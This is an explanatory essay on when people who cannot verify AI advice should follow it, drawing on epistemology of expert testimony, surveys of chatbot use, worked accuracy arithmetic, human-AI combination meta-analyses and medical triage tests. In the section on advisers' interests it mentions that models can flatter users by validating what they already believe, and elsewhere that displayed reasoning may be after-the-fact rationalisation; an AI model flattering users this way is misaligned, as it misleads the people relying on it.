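# When AI advice is worth taking by people who cannot check it

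## What it means to take advice you cannot check

People ask AI models about symptoms, contracts, debts and jobs, and many of them cannot tell whether the answers are right. An AI model here means a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text and replies to questions in ordinary language. Most people encounter one as a chatbot such as ChatGPT, or as the summary above search results. Patients have a similar problem with doctors, whose reasoning they can rarely judge, and philosophers had worked on the problem for decades before chatbots arrived.

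Suppose Anna gets a sudden, severe headache at ten in the evening. She knows little more than that most headaches pass but one that comes on suddenly can be the first sign of bleeding in the brain. She describes the pain to a chatbot and asks whether to go to hospital, and it tells her to go now.

Anna is a *non-expert*: she lacks the knowledge to judge the content of an answer in the field it concerns. She would be a non-expert on this medical question even if she were an excellent tax lawyer. The answer she received is *uncheckable advice* because she cannot, with reasonable effort, establish whether it is correct before she has to act. Acting on the answer is *reliance*, and keeping or choosing a different one is an *override*. *Overreliance* is following the AI when it is wrong, as Anna would have done if the chatbot had told her to sleep it off while a blood vessel was bleeding and she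 had followed that advice. *Underreliance* is rejecting the AI's answer when it is right. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) puts overreliance first among the problems that these systems create for their users. One cause of overreliance is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than the evidence calls for.

Without the chatbot, Anna would still have decided something, using her own judgement, a web search, or a call to her sister or a nurse's telephone line. That decision is her *baseline*. One evening's outcome is not enough to compare the baseline with the chatbot, so we use *expected accuracy*, the share of decisions of a given kind that would come out right under a given way of deciding. Suppose, with invented figures, that a thousand people with headaches like Anna's followed the chatbot and 850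 of them ended up where they ought to be, in hospital or in bed. Following the chatbot would then have an expected accuracy of 85% for that kind of decision. The baseline also has an expected accuracy, which differs from person to person.

The chatbot may add that it is 90% sure. *Calibration* is how closely an adviser's stated confidence matches how often it is right, so a well-calibrated adviser is right nine times in ten when it says it is 90% sure. *Calibrated deference* means following advice more readily the more likely it is to be right. Anna might also ask a second chatbot, but its agreement is weaker evidence if the two have *correlated errors*, mistakes that both tend to make on the same questions. Or she might ask for a different *answer format*, such as a bare verdict, a quoted source, a list of steps or, in mathematics, a proof that a computer program has checked. The format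 affects the *checking cost*, the time, money and skill it takes to test an answer or part of it. Anna can look up a sentence quoted from a health service's page in a minute, but she has nothing to look up if the answer is just "go now".

### Content, record and outcome

"Cannot check" covers several inabilities, and a person can have one without the others. Anna cannot check the content of the answer, because that takes a neurologist or a scan. She probably cannot check the adviser's record either, since she doesn't know how often this model has been right about headaches. She may or may not be able to check the outcome afterwards.

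Alvin Goldman, a philosopher of knowledge, calls a statement esoteric if a novice cannot find out whether it is true and exoteric if a novice can (*Experts*, 2001). He points out that the same statement can change from one to the other. His example is a prediction that there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Hardly anyone alive when he wrote could have verified it, but anyone on the street in Santa Fe that day will be able to. Similarly, a driver who has no idea why the car stalls can still see whether it runs after the mechanic has finished.

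Anna's case is less clear-cut than the eclipse. If the hospital finds a bleed, she learns that the advice was right. If the scan is clear, she learns that she had no bleed, but the advice may still have been right, since sending people with such symptoms for a scan can be good advice even when most scans come back clear. If she stays at home and the pain fades, she may never learn anything. It can take thirty years to find out whether advice about a pension was good, and the person who asked for advice about a will is dead by the time anyone can tell. Even when the outcome becomes known, it comes too late for the decision at hand, though it adds to the adviser's record and so helps with the next decision. Where outcomes stay hidden, that record is also hard to get.

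How far a person can check advice is a matter of degree. Goldman assumes that time, cost or ability keeps his novices from becoming experts before they must judge, and each of those limits can be loose or tight. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) uses the term "epistemic access" for a user's practical ability to inspect, interpret and contest the basis of an output, and a person can have more or less of it. Comparing the cost of a check with what it would save turns this into a yes-or-no question. Suppose a wrong answer about a tax deduction would cost £200, and there is a one in five chance that the answer is wrong. A check that catches every such error saves £40 on average. The advice is therefore checkable if an accountant charges £30 to look at it, but uncheckable in the sense defined above if the accountant charges £60, even though the answer is the same. Anna's case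 is odder, because she can conclusively check the advice to go to hospital only by going.

### Hardwig on depending on what others know

The philosopher John Hardwig argued that a rational person in Anna's position need not suspend belief or study the matter until she can judge for herself. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) considers a layman B who has good reasons to believe that an expert A has good reasons to believe some claim p. B has not done the inquiry behind p, and may be unable to do it, assess A's evidence, or even understand that evidence. Hardwig holds that B's belief in p can still be rational. Otherwise, most beliefs in any complex culture would be irrational, and the more a culture knew, the less rational its members would become.

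Hardwig also responds to the advice to think for oneself. A person with enough talent might escape dependence on a particular expert, though in some subjects no amount of study would be enough. Hardwig, who struggled with freshman calculus, doubts that he could ever grasp the evidence for relativity. And a person who tried to think for himself on every subject would end up with crude and untested beliefs. Experts rely on one another too. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how a given number in it was obtained. He accepts that laymen can have grounds for refusing to defer, since an expert may have a stake in the matter, be lying, or be covering for colleagues.

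Hardwig says that B's reasons, though good, are not evidence for p itself, because the case for p is no stronger once B has found out about A. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects this claim but keeps Hardwig's point about dependence. Almassi's version seems to fit Anna's case better, because she cares whether the chatbot's reply makes it more likely that she needs a hospital, and it can do that even if she sees none of the medical facts behind it.

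It is harder to say whether Hardwig's argument applies to a machine. His B trusts A because A has conducted the inquiry, and a language model has never examined a patient. Boisseau (2026) has argued against the analogy between AI and human experts. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the analogy was meant to show only that AI can be a source of epistemic authority, a source whose word deserves special weight, and not that it is an expert. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper from Google, similarly argue that a system can give justified outputs without understanding the truth, so long as it reliably tracks it. On that view, Hardwig's argument still permits Anna to trust the chatbot, but only if she has some reason to think it is reliable about headaches, which his argument does not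 give her.

### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Goldman thought Hardwig had made the layman's trust sound blinder than it has to be. A novice who lacks the expert's reasons may still have reasons to think the expert has good ones, and Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that could supply them. His novice faces two experts who disagree. Anna usually has one adviser and her own baseline, but the same kinds of evidence bear on her choice.

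The first is the *arguments* the experts give. A novice can seldom judge the premises but can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, which Goldman counts as a real but inconclusive sign of expertise. Quick, smooth answers are a much weaker sign, since a well-coached witness can give them too. An AI model can supply any number of arguments, but Marchal and colleagues warn that the reasoning it displays may be a rationalisation after the fact. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that such displays encourage people to see the model as their superior and defer to it.

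The second is *agreement* from other experts. Goldman measures the weight of an adviser's word by dividing how likely the adviser is to assert the claim if it is true by how likely if it is false. Suppose a chatbot says "hospital" in 80% of the cases that need one and 20% of those that do not (again, invented figures). The ratio is 4, which raises Anna's chance of needing a hospital from 50% to 80%. If a second adviser, equally good and with independent errors, agrees, the combined ratio is 16 and her chance rises to about 94%. But if the second adviser merely repeats the first, it is certain to agree whether the first is right or wrong, so its own ratio is 1 and Anna stays at 80%. Goldman shows that this can also happen when the repetition is imperfect. If the second adviser follows the first only 40% of the time, its agreement still adds nothing if it does so equally often when the first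 is right and when it is wrong. With AI, second opinions are nearly free, but Marchal and colleagues point out that models that learn from overlapping data towards similar objectives may converge in their behaviour.

*Credentials* come third. Goldman treats them as a form of agreement, because a degree or licence records that established experts found the holder competent. A general-purpose chatbot has little comparable to a medical licence, and Marchal and colleagues include new credentialing systems among the institutions that still need to be built.

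An adviser's *interests* also matter. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) suggests that AI may have fewer conflicts of interest than human experts because it works without social or economic pressure. That seems too optimistic, because companies with products to sell train the models, and models can flatter users by validating what they already believe.

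The last is the *track record*, which Goldman thinks may be the novice's best source. A novice can use it whenever claims they could not check at first become checkable later. AI models have many published test scores, but most come from fixed sets of narrow questions and may be a poor guide to the quality of a model's advice about Anna's headache.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a 2024 reply to Goldman, questions whether novices can use such evidence well. It agrees that novices have no hope of settling the issue themselves, but doubts that they reliably do better by judging the testifiers. This doubt applies most to cues a novice picks up from the conversation itself, such as fluency, and less to a record that someone else has measured and published.

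### How many people do this

The practice is now common. A Pew Research Center survey found that 49% of US adults use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier, as reported in TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026). People also get AI answers without opening a chatbot. *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* (Southern, 2026) reports that 60% of adults read AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results.

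The closest figures for health come from KFF, an American research organisation. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) found that 32% of US adults had turned to a chatbot for health information in the past year, most of them for quick advice. One in five of these users gave the cost of care or trouble getting it as a major reason. A later KFF poll (2026) put monthly use at 29%, up from 17% two years before. In 2024, KFF found that 56% of adults, and half of those who used AI, were not confident that they could tell whether what a chatbot told them was true.

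The most detailed evidence on trust comes from *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026), an online survey of 2,002 adults conducted in December 2025. Each respondent rated six sources of information on two topics drawn at random from six, so about 670 people rated the sources on each topic.

| Topic | Trust AI chatbots at least somewhat | Trust them very much |
| --- | --- | --- |
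| Public services | 70.8% | 23.5% |
| Climate change | 69.8% | 24.4% |
| Legal matters | 69.0% | 18.7% |
| Health | 66.9% | 18.0% |
| Elections | 63.0% | 15.6% |
| Personal relationships | 37.6% | 9.7% |

On every topic, respondents trusted experts and online search more than chatbots, and on every topic except climate change they also trusted friends and family more. Trust in chatbots is probably somewhat lower in the country as a whole than in this sample. The respondents came from Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in studies, and 92.7% of them had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC. Regular users had 3.3 to 4.5 times the odds of trusting what chatbots told them.

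None of these figures measures whether the trust is deserved. Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, reports that nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health find the information helpful, but readers can find an answer helpful because it is clear and calming, even when it is wrong. The fact that people trust doctors more also settles little, because a doctor is not always available. Anna may have no doctor to ask at ten in the evening, and the one in five who turned to a chatbot because care was too expensive or too hard to get were often in the same position. For Anna, the relevant question is whether following the AI's answer has a higher expected accuracy than her baseline, which is what she would otherwise have done, for decisions of this kind made by someone with her knowledge and access to help.

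## Comparing the AI's accuracy with your alternative

If a person always follows the AI on a given kind of question, their expected accuracy is *a*, the share of those questions that the AI answers correctly when that person asks them. If they never follow it, their expected accuracy is *h*, the share they would get right with their baseline. Always following the AI therefore beats the baseline exactly when *a* is greater than *h*.

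The AI can meet this condition even if it is far from perfect and the person doesn't understand its answers. An AI that is wrong three times in ten is worth following for someone who would otherwise be wrong four times in ten.

Following the chatbot's advice will still harm some people. Of the thousand people with headaches like Anna's, 850 ended up in the right place by following it. Suppose a web search would have put 700 of them in the right place. Compared with the search, the chatbot might have led to a better result for 230 people and a worse one for 80, a net gain of 150. The choice would make no difference for the other 690. The 80 have a legitimate grievance, but nobody knows beforehand who they are, and Anna is nearly three times as likely to be among the 230 as among the 80.

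### The same AI against different baselines

Even for one chatbot and one kind of headache, whether the chatbot is good enough for medical advice depends on what the person would do without it. In this example, Anna's chatbot is right 85% of the time (all these figures are invented). If she would otherwise toss a coin, following the chatbot raises her chance of being right by 35 percentage points. If she would search the web and get it right 70% of the time, the chatbot raises her chance by 15 points. If she would call a nurse who is right 90% of the time, following the chatbot instead lowers her chance by 5 points.

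The baseline is what the person would otherwise do, but published comparisons between AI and doctors often use a baseline that few patients face. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* in which an AI system reached the right diagnosis in 80 to 85.5% of cases and 21 physicians averaged 20%. But the journal's cases are extreme, and the physicians were generalists who had to work without search engines or colleagues. If a patient has an ordinary complaint and her doctor can look things up and refer her to a specialist, the diagnosis will be right much more than 20% of the time. The AI's score may not carry over to her either, since her account of her symptoms will differ from a case written up for a medical journal.

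### When the person and the AI disagree

Ben is a tenant who keeps having to decide yes/no questions about his rights, such as whether his landlord may charge him for a worn carpet. On his own he is right 60% of the time, and the AI is right 80% of the time. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so that the AI is no more likely to be wrong where Ben is wrong. A hundred questions then divide up like this:

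| | AI right | AI wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ben right | 48 | 12 |
| Ben wrong | 32 | 8 |

They disagree on 44 questions, and the AI is right on 32 of those, or 73%. In general, when two advisers with independent errors disagree on a yes/no question, the AI is right with probability

*a*(1 − *h*) / [*a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*)].

When Ben and the AI disagree, the AI's chance of being right falls below 80% because Ben's dissent is some evidence against it, but the AI is still more likely to be right than he is. The AI's odds of being right are 4 to 1 and Ben's are 1.5 to 1, and dividing the first by the second gives about 2.7 to 1 in the AI's favour. If Ben compromises by siding with the AI in a randomly chosen half of their disagreements, he will be right 70% of the time overall, midway between his own 60% and the AI's 80%.

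Treating Ben's errors and the AI's as independent is a strong assumption, since both may have picked up the same popular myth about deposits. If they are both wrong on 16 questions instead of 8, while each keeps the same overall accuracy, they disagree on only 28 questions, and the AI is right on 24 of those (86%). On the 72 where they agree, they are right 78% of the time, slightly less often than the AI is overall. The AI is therefore more likely to be right when Ben disagrees with it than when he agrees, though he would probably expect the opposite.

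On yes/no questions, the AI is right in most disagreements whenever *a* exceeds *h*, whatever the correlation between its errors and Ben's. This is because the number of disagreements it gets right minus the number Ben gets right always equals the difference between their total scores, here 80 − 60 = 20. With more than two possible answers, both can be wrong and still disagree. If that happened in all 8 of the table's double failures, Ben and the AI would disagree on 52 questions. The AI would be right on 62% of these and Ben on 23%, so the AI's answer would still be the better choice of the two. On the other 15%, a third answer would be right.

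Ben can beat 80% only if he knows something about where the AI is weak. Suppose half his questions concern deposits, where the AI is right 95% of the time and he is guessing, and half concern repairs, where the AI is right 65% of the time and he is right 70%. If he follows the AI on deposits and overrides it on repairs, he will be right 82.5% of the time. He is still comparing *a* with *h*, but separately for each kind of question. A later section covers rules for overriding the AI case by case.

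### Averaging two estimates

Many questions have numerical answers, and for these Ben can choose a value between his own estimate and the AI's. Suppose he wants to know what a locksmith should charge. His estimates have a *spread* (the standard deviation, a measure of the typical size of an error) of £20, and the AI's have a spread of £10. Assume that neither set of estimates tends to be too high or too low, and that their errors are independent.

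The plain average of Ben's estimate and the AI's has a spread of £11.20, which is worse than the AI's £10 alone. The squares of independent errors add up, so half of Ben's error contributes 10² = 100 and half of the AI's contributes 5² = 25. The sum is 125, and its square root is about 11.2. Half of Ben's error therefore contributes as much as the AI's whole error, which also has a square of 100. Averaging helps when one estimate is too high and the other too low, because the errors cancel, but a small error cannot cancel much of a large one. The plain average would beat the AI only if Ben's spread were below about £17.30, or √3 times the AI's.

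The best weights are inversely proportional to the squared spreads. That gives Ben's estimate 20% and the AI's 80%, and the combined spread falls to £8.90. So the weaker estimate helps when it gets a small weight. It could not help in this way on Ben's yes/no questions, because he had to pick one answer or the other.

The improvement from £10 to £8.90 is modest, and it disappears if the errors are correlated enough. At a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for Ben's estimate is zero. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) compared people's forecasts with those of GPT-5 models. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.96 on questions from a forecasting benchmark, but 0.22 on forecasts of the results of 43 social science experiments. The correlation evidently depends heavily on the subject, and Ben has no obvious way of finding out what it is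 for locksmiths.

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) found that people who receive someone else's estimate move towards it but give their own more weight than it deserves, which is called egocentric discounting. One likely reason is that they know the grounds for their own opinion but not the adviser's. Soll and Larrick (2009) found that the average adjustment hides variation, since people often choose one of the two estimates outright, frequently their own, when averaging the two would have been more accurate. These experiments used human advice. If Ben treats the AI's advice the same way and gives his own estimate 70% of the weight, his spread is £14.30, which is better than his own £20 but worse than if he had copied the AI's figure.

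### What the theorems say

An ideal reasoner would not make Ben's mistake. Such a reasoner, judging by their present estimates, will expect getting free information before making a choice to be at least as good on average as choosing straight away, and better if there is some chance that the information will change the choice. This theorem is usually credited to the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1967, but Pettigrew (2024) points out in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* that Janina Hosiasson had already proved the central result in 1931.

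This is not obvious, because true information can mislead. In Pettigrew's example, someone thinks that sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying in is worth 8 units to them whatever the weather, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, an average of 7, so they plan to stay in. Then they learn that it is not raining. That raises the average value of going out to 10, so they go out. If it is windy, they get 6 instead of the 8 they would have got without the information. But finding out whether it is raining is still better on average. Two times in three they will go out, for an average of 10, and one time in three they will stay in, for 8. That averages 9.3, compared with 8 for never finding out.

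For Ben's yes/no questions, the theorem means that if asking is free, he should always ask and then give the answer its proper weight. His expected accuracy will then be at least as high as the better of his own and the AI's. If the AI is right 80% of the time, he follows it and is right 80% of the time. If it is right only 55% of the time, he ignores it and keeps his own 60%.

A non-expert can easily fail to meet the theorem's assumptions. Asking may have drawbacks, such as ten minutes lost to typing when Anna may have a bleed, but these only need to be subtracted from the benefit. A harder requirement is that the person must draw the right conclusion from the answer. In Pettigrew's example, a handkerchief is equally likely to be rose, teal or ochre. When asked, its owner says "rose or teal" if it is either of those, and "teal or ochre" if it is ochre. Both replies are true. A bet on teal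 wins 3 units or loses 2, which is a bad bet at one chance in three. But someone who takes either reply at face value will put teal at 50%, accept the bet every time and lose on average. Someone who knew the owner's habits would realise that "teal or ochre" always means ochre, refuse the bet in that case, and gain on average.

Few non-experts know what a chatbot tends to say. If it mentions brain tumours in reply to almost every headache, a reader who does not know this will be more alarmed than the evidence warrants, even if each reply is true.

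The theorem also assumes that the person has definite probabilities. Anna might only be able to say that the chatbot is right somewhere between 50% and 90% of the time. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's result does not carry over to people with such imprecise beliefs, given the plausible rules for how they should choose. Pettigrew adds that it can fail for people who are especially averse to risk.

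Byun and Wilder model how such uncertainty limits what a person can gain from an AI's predictions. Someone who knows exactly how closely the predictions follow the truth can benefit from any new information in them. Someone who knows only that the connection has at least a certain strength may want a rule that is sure to do better on average than ignoring the AI. Such a rule exists if the AI tends to err high where the person errs low. If they tend to err in the same direction, it exists only when the AI is good enough and the person's own judgement poor enough to make up for the shared error. On the forecasting benchmark, combining the two in this cautious way gave no measurable gain over the best use of the human forecasts alone. Telling the model to reason as a contrarian cut the correlation from 0.96 to 0.50 but hardly improved the result. However, someone who is content with good odds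 rather than a guarantee can reasonably use the AI in cases where following this rule would mean ignoring it.

Good's theorem leaves the decision with the person who asked. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) considers when to hand it over. It defines deferring to an expert as preferring, for any decision, that it be made with the expert's probabilities rather than your own, while you still decide what the outcomes are worth. Its main result is that deferring in this sense is equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy. It is also equivalent to following a rule about how to respond to the expert's estimates. For example, if you learn that a forecaster expects at least 10 millimetres of rain, you should then expect at least 10 millimetres yourself.

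One popular theory of deference doesn't match this definition. Dorst and colleagues describe an adviser who always gives 80% to the wrong one of two possibilities, while you have no idea which is right and give each 50%. If you let this adviser bet for you, you will lose every time, yet the popular theory, unlike the power-of-attorney definition, counts you as deferring to them.

The words "every reasonable measure" matter because you can expect an adviser to be more accurate than you by one measure and still expect some of its choices to be mistakes. Dorst and colleagues construct an adviser who half the time has the same opinions as you, and half the time is 90% sure of a claim that you expect to be true in only 80% of those cases. You expect this adviser to be more accurate than you by the Brier score, a common measure based on the squared gap between a stated probability and the truth.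 But suppose that some treatment is worth having only if the claim is at least 85% likely. When the adviser is 90% sure, it would choose the treatment, which would be a mistake by your own estimate of 80%. The simple comparison of *a* with *h* avoids this problem only where the two kinds of error are about equally bad, and a later section covers the other cases.

None of this shows whether Anna's chatbot deserves deference. The theorem concerns what she expects, so if she greatly overrates the chatbot, she can meet the theorem's conditions and still be misled. It also assumes that the adviser gives probabilities, but the advice to "go now" already reflects some judgement about how bad a missed bleed would be compared with a wasted evening. And Anna would want to defer to the chatbot only on some subjects, much as people trust a forecaster about rain but not about whether to throw out old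 bananas. The link with accuracy holds for a single quantity such as rainfall. Dorst and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that the full equivalence with handing over decisions also holds one question at a time.

### What people achieve with AI in experiments

In theory, someone who knows how accurate the AI and their alternative are, and uses that knowledge properly, should do at least as well as the better of the two. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, checked this against 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 that measured people alone, the AI alone, and the two together.

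One group of researchers ran the same experiment on several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by simply accepting its answers. People identifying birds in photographs were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so the combination beat both. Across the whole collection, too, the combination did worse than the AI alone where the AI was better than people, and better than either where people were better than the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at telling when to trust it. If so, a non-expert will usually be in the same position as the people judging hotel reviews.

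Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis in October for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. The two sets of studies hardly overlap, and most of the earlier studies tested older and simpler kinds of AI. To combine tests with different scales, both analyses use Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

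| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

On average, people do better with AI than without it, but worse than the stronger of the two would have done alone. Ben's locksmith estimate followed the same pattern. In some experiments the human was the stronger one, so the second row of the table does not by itself show that people should have followed the AI. The 2024 analysis separates the two cases, and the shortfall was larger where the AI was stronger, at −0.54.

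The shortfall of −0.35 rests on much less evidence than the gain of 0.53, because only 171 of the results, from 54 experiments, came from studies that also tested the AI alone. Eight of those experiments were outliers, and without them the shortfall shrinks to −0.20, which is still statistically significant. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, which can be a sign that studies with disappointing results went unpublished, but a second test for missing studies found none.

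The results also vary widely. In the 2026 analysis, about 93% of the variation reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to what will happen with one chatbot and one kind of question. Vaccaro and colleagues looked for features that might explain the differences. Online crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants. People gained more when the AI was better at the task than they were, when the two divided the work, and when the AI explained its answers. The 2024 analysis had found no significant effect of explanations, so that last result is especially tentative. All these comparisons are exploratory because the features overlap between studies and the analysis doesn't correct for the number of comparisons.

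AI agents did nearly all of the work for the 2026 analysis, from finding papers to extracting the numbers. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. A second agent, using another company's model, agreed with 90% of the decisions about which abstracts to keep and 83% of the decisions about which full papers to include. It found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in the 30 papers it checked. But Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that models from different companies may make the same mistakes, so this agreement has the same weakness as the agreement between Ben and his AI. The analysis also leaves out unpublished work and anything not in English, and it combines gains in speed, accuracy and creative quality, although someone who only wants the right answer cares mainly about accuracy.

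For a person deciding whether to follow an AI, the most useful number in these experiments is the AI's score when working alone, because that is the score they would get by always accepting its answer. But this holds only if the AI has the same information when it advises them as it had when it was scored. In the hotel and bird experiments it did, because it judged the same reviews and photographs that the participants saw. Anna's chatbot has only what she types. If she leaves out that the pain came on suddenly, her *a* may be far below the same model's score on a complete description.

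## Finding out how accurate the AI is on your kind of question

Anna cannot tell whether the answer on her screen is right, but she can estimate *a*, the share of such answers that are right, because other people can grade many of them. She can look for published tests on similar questions, for audits in which professionals checked the AI's real advice, and at her own past questions whose answers later became known. Each of these gives a percentage for a particular collection of questions, which may not resemble hers. A later section covers a different kind of clue, the chatbot's statement of how sure it is.

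### A published test and its average

In a published test, experts write questions, settle the correct answers, and count how often a model gives them. A prominent test of Anna's kind of question is *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* by Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. It measured how well ChatGPT Health, a consumer health service that OpenAI had launched the month before, handled triage, the decision about how urgently someone needs care.

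Clinicians wrote two versions of each of 30 medical problems, one with only symptoms and history and the other with laboratory results, vital signs and examination findings added. The researchers sent each of these 60 cases to ChatGPT Health 16 times, varying the patient's race and gender, whether friends or family had played down the symptoms, and whether something stood in the way of getting care. ChatGPT Health had to pick one of four answers, from "fine to monitor at home" to "go to the ER now". Half of the 960 replies were to cases with a single correct answer.

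| Correct advice | Replies | Right | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The average over these cases is 66%, which is far from the figure in any row. The average also depends on how strict the marking is. For the other 480 replies, the physicians accepted either of two neighbouring letters, and ChatGPT Health was right 96% of the time, which brings the average over all 960 to 81%.

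The mix of cases matters as much. Suppose that 70% of the people who actually ask such questions could stay at home, 20% should see a doctor within weeks, 8% within two days, and 2% should go to hospital at once (these shares are invented). With the accuracies in the table, 50% of them would get the right advice. If they could give only their symptoms and history, like most people at home, the figure would drop to 28%, because ChatGPT Health told only 3 of 64 patients with minor complaints to stay at home when it had only that information. Most of those errors send someone to a doctor unnecessarily, which is usually less harmful than missing an emergency, but both errors count equally in an average.

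So Anna should look for the row closest to her own case, but the rows are based on very few patients. The 64 emergency replies concern two patients, one with worsening asthma and one with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. ChatGPT Health rated the asthma too low in 28 of 32 replies and the ketoacidosis in 5 of 32. The finding that it under-rated more than half of emergencies therefore comes mostly from one asthma patient, who had been wheezing for twelve hours despite using an inhaler four times. In its replies, ChatGPT Health treated this patient's ability to speak in full sentences as a reassuring sign.

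Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested four textbook emergencies (a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a torn aorta) and reported them separately. ChatGPT Health told the patient to go to the emergency department in all 128 replies. Pooling these four with the other two emergencies lowers the share it rated too low from 52% to 17%. The test did not include Anna's sudden headache, but that is a well-known warning sign, so I expect ChatGPT Health would handle it more like the stroke than the asthma.

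Breaking the results down by medical field makes the problem worse. ChatGPT Health's accuracy in lung medicine was 12.5%, but that figure is based on only one patient, the one with asthma.

### The dispute over multiple choice

According to Pulse Today, OpenAI responded that the test did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, and that the company keeps updating the model. The first point has some merit, because the chatbot was instructed to rely only on the message it was given and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first.

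Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues tested the effect of these instructions in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026). They first gave five models an asthma case of their own, 25 times requiring a letter as the answer and 25 times letting the model answer in its own words. When a letter was required, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency department, GPT-5.2 chose it 4 times and Gemini 3 Flash 6 times. All three recommended it every time when they could use their own words. The other two, both Claude models, were right every time in both formats.

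When the researchers tested six models on one version of each of the original 60 cases, the effect mostly went the other way. This weakens what seemed like strong evidence that multiple choice caused the failure. The last column below covers the asthma and ketoacidosis cases behind the original 52%.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Right, all cases | Emergencies rated too low |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
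| Original | Letter, with the original instructions | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| As a patient might write it | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| As a patient might write it | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The 50% depends partly on how the replies were scored. Two AI judges had to turn each free-text reply into one of the four letters. Models typically told the asthma patient to be seen within hours, at urgent care or an emergency department. They typically told the ketoacidosis patient who had no test results to check glucose and ketones at once, and to go to the emergency department if the levels were high or there was no way to check. The judges often marked such advice as "see a doctor within 24–48 hours", which counted as a miss. A physician who reviewed two of these replies considered them safe. Across all the cases, 60% of the free-text replies made the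 urgent step depend on something the patient still had to find out or report, and the test ended before the patient could do so.

An earlier version of the paper by Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggested that natural conversation fixes the problem, but they now make a more modest claim about how much of the original failure was due to the format. The models wrote new replies for each format, so the comparison cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how it was scored. The researchers also could not test ChatGPT Health itself, because OpenAI did not offer it in their region. In every format, most models rated the urgency of the asthma case without test results too low. However, the team's physician doubted that this patient had to go to the emergency department at all, so part of this apparent failure may be an error in the answer key. The results make the 52% look like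 a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies, but they do not provide a better one.

There is no simple correction for the format either. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, ran the cases on three smaller models whose internal activity can be inspected. With the cases in patients' wording, multiple choice lowered one model's accuracy by 17 percentage points and raised another's by 10. In all three models, a simple statistical classifier could tell from this activity whether a case might need emergency care, almost perfectly and about equally well in both formats. The signal was weaker at the point where the model picked its letter. The format thus seems to mainly affect how a model turns a case into an answer, and less how it reads the case.

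A multiple-choice test score could be too high or too low for Anna, who will get a paragraph of prose. A test in which ordinary people type their own questions would be a better guide, since a model can do much better alone than with a user.

### Audits, and what a clean one proves

In an audit, someone who can judge the AI's answers checks a sample of real ones. Suppose a housing charity collects 100 replies that tenants like Ben received from a chatbot, and pays a lawyer £30 to check each one. That costs £3,000, far more than any tenant would pay, but it comes to 60p each if 5,000 tenants use the result. At that price, Ben and the other tenants can afford to learn the chatbot's error rate, though Ben still can't check whether a particular reply is correct.

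Even if the lawyer finds no errors, the error rate could still be above zero, since a rare mistake may not show up in 100 answers. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen answers are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At an error rate of 3%, the chance that all 100 answers are correct is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5%. Any higher rate would have produced at least one error more than 95% of the time, so we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3%.

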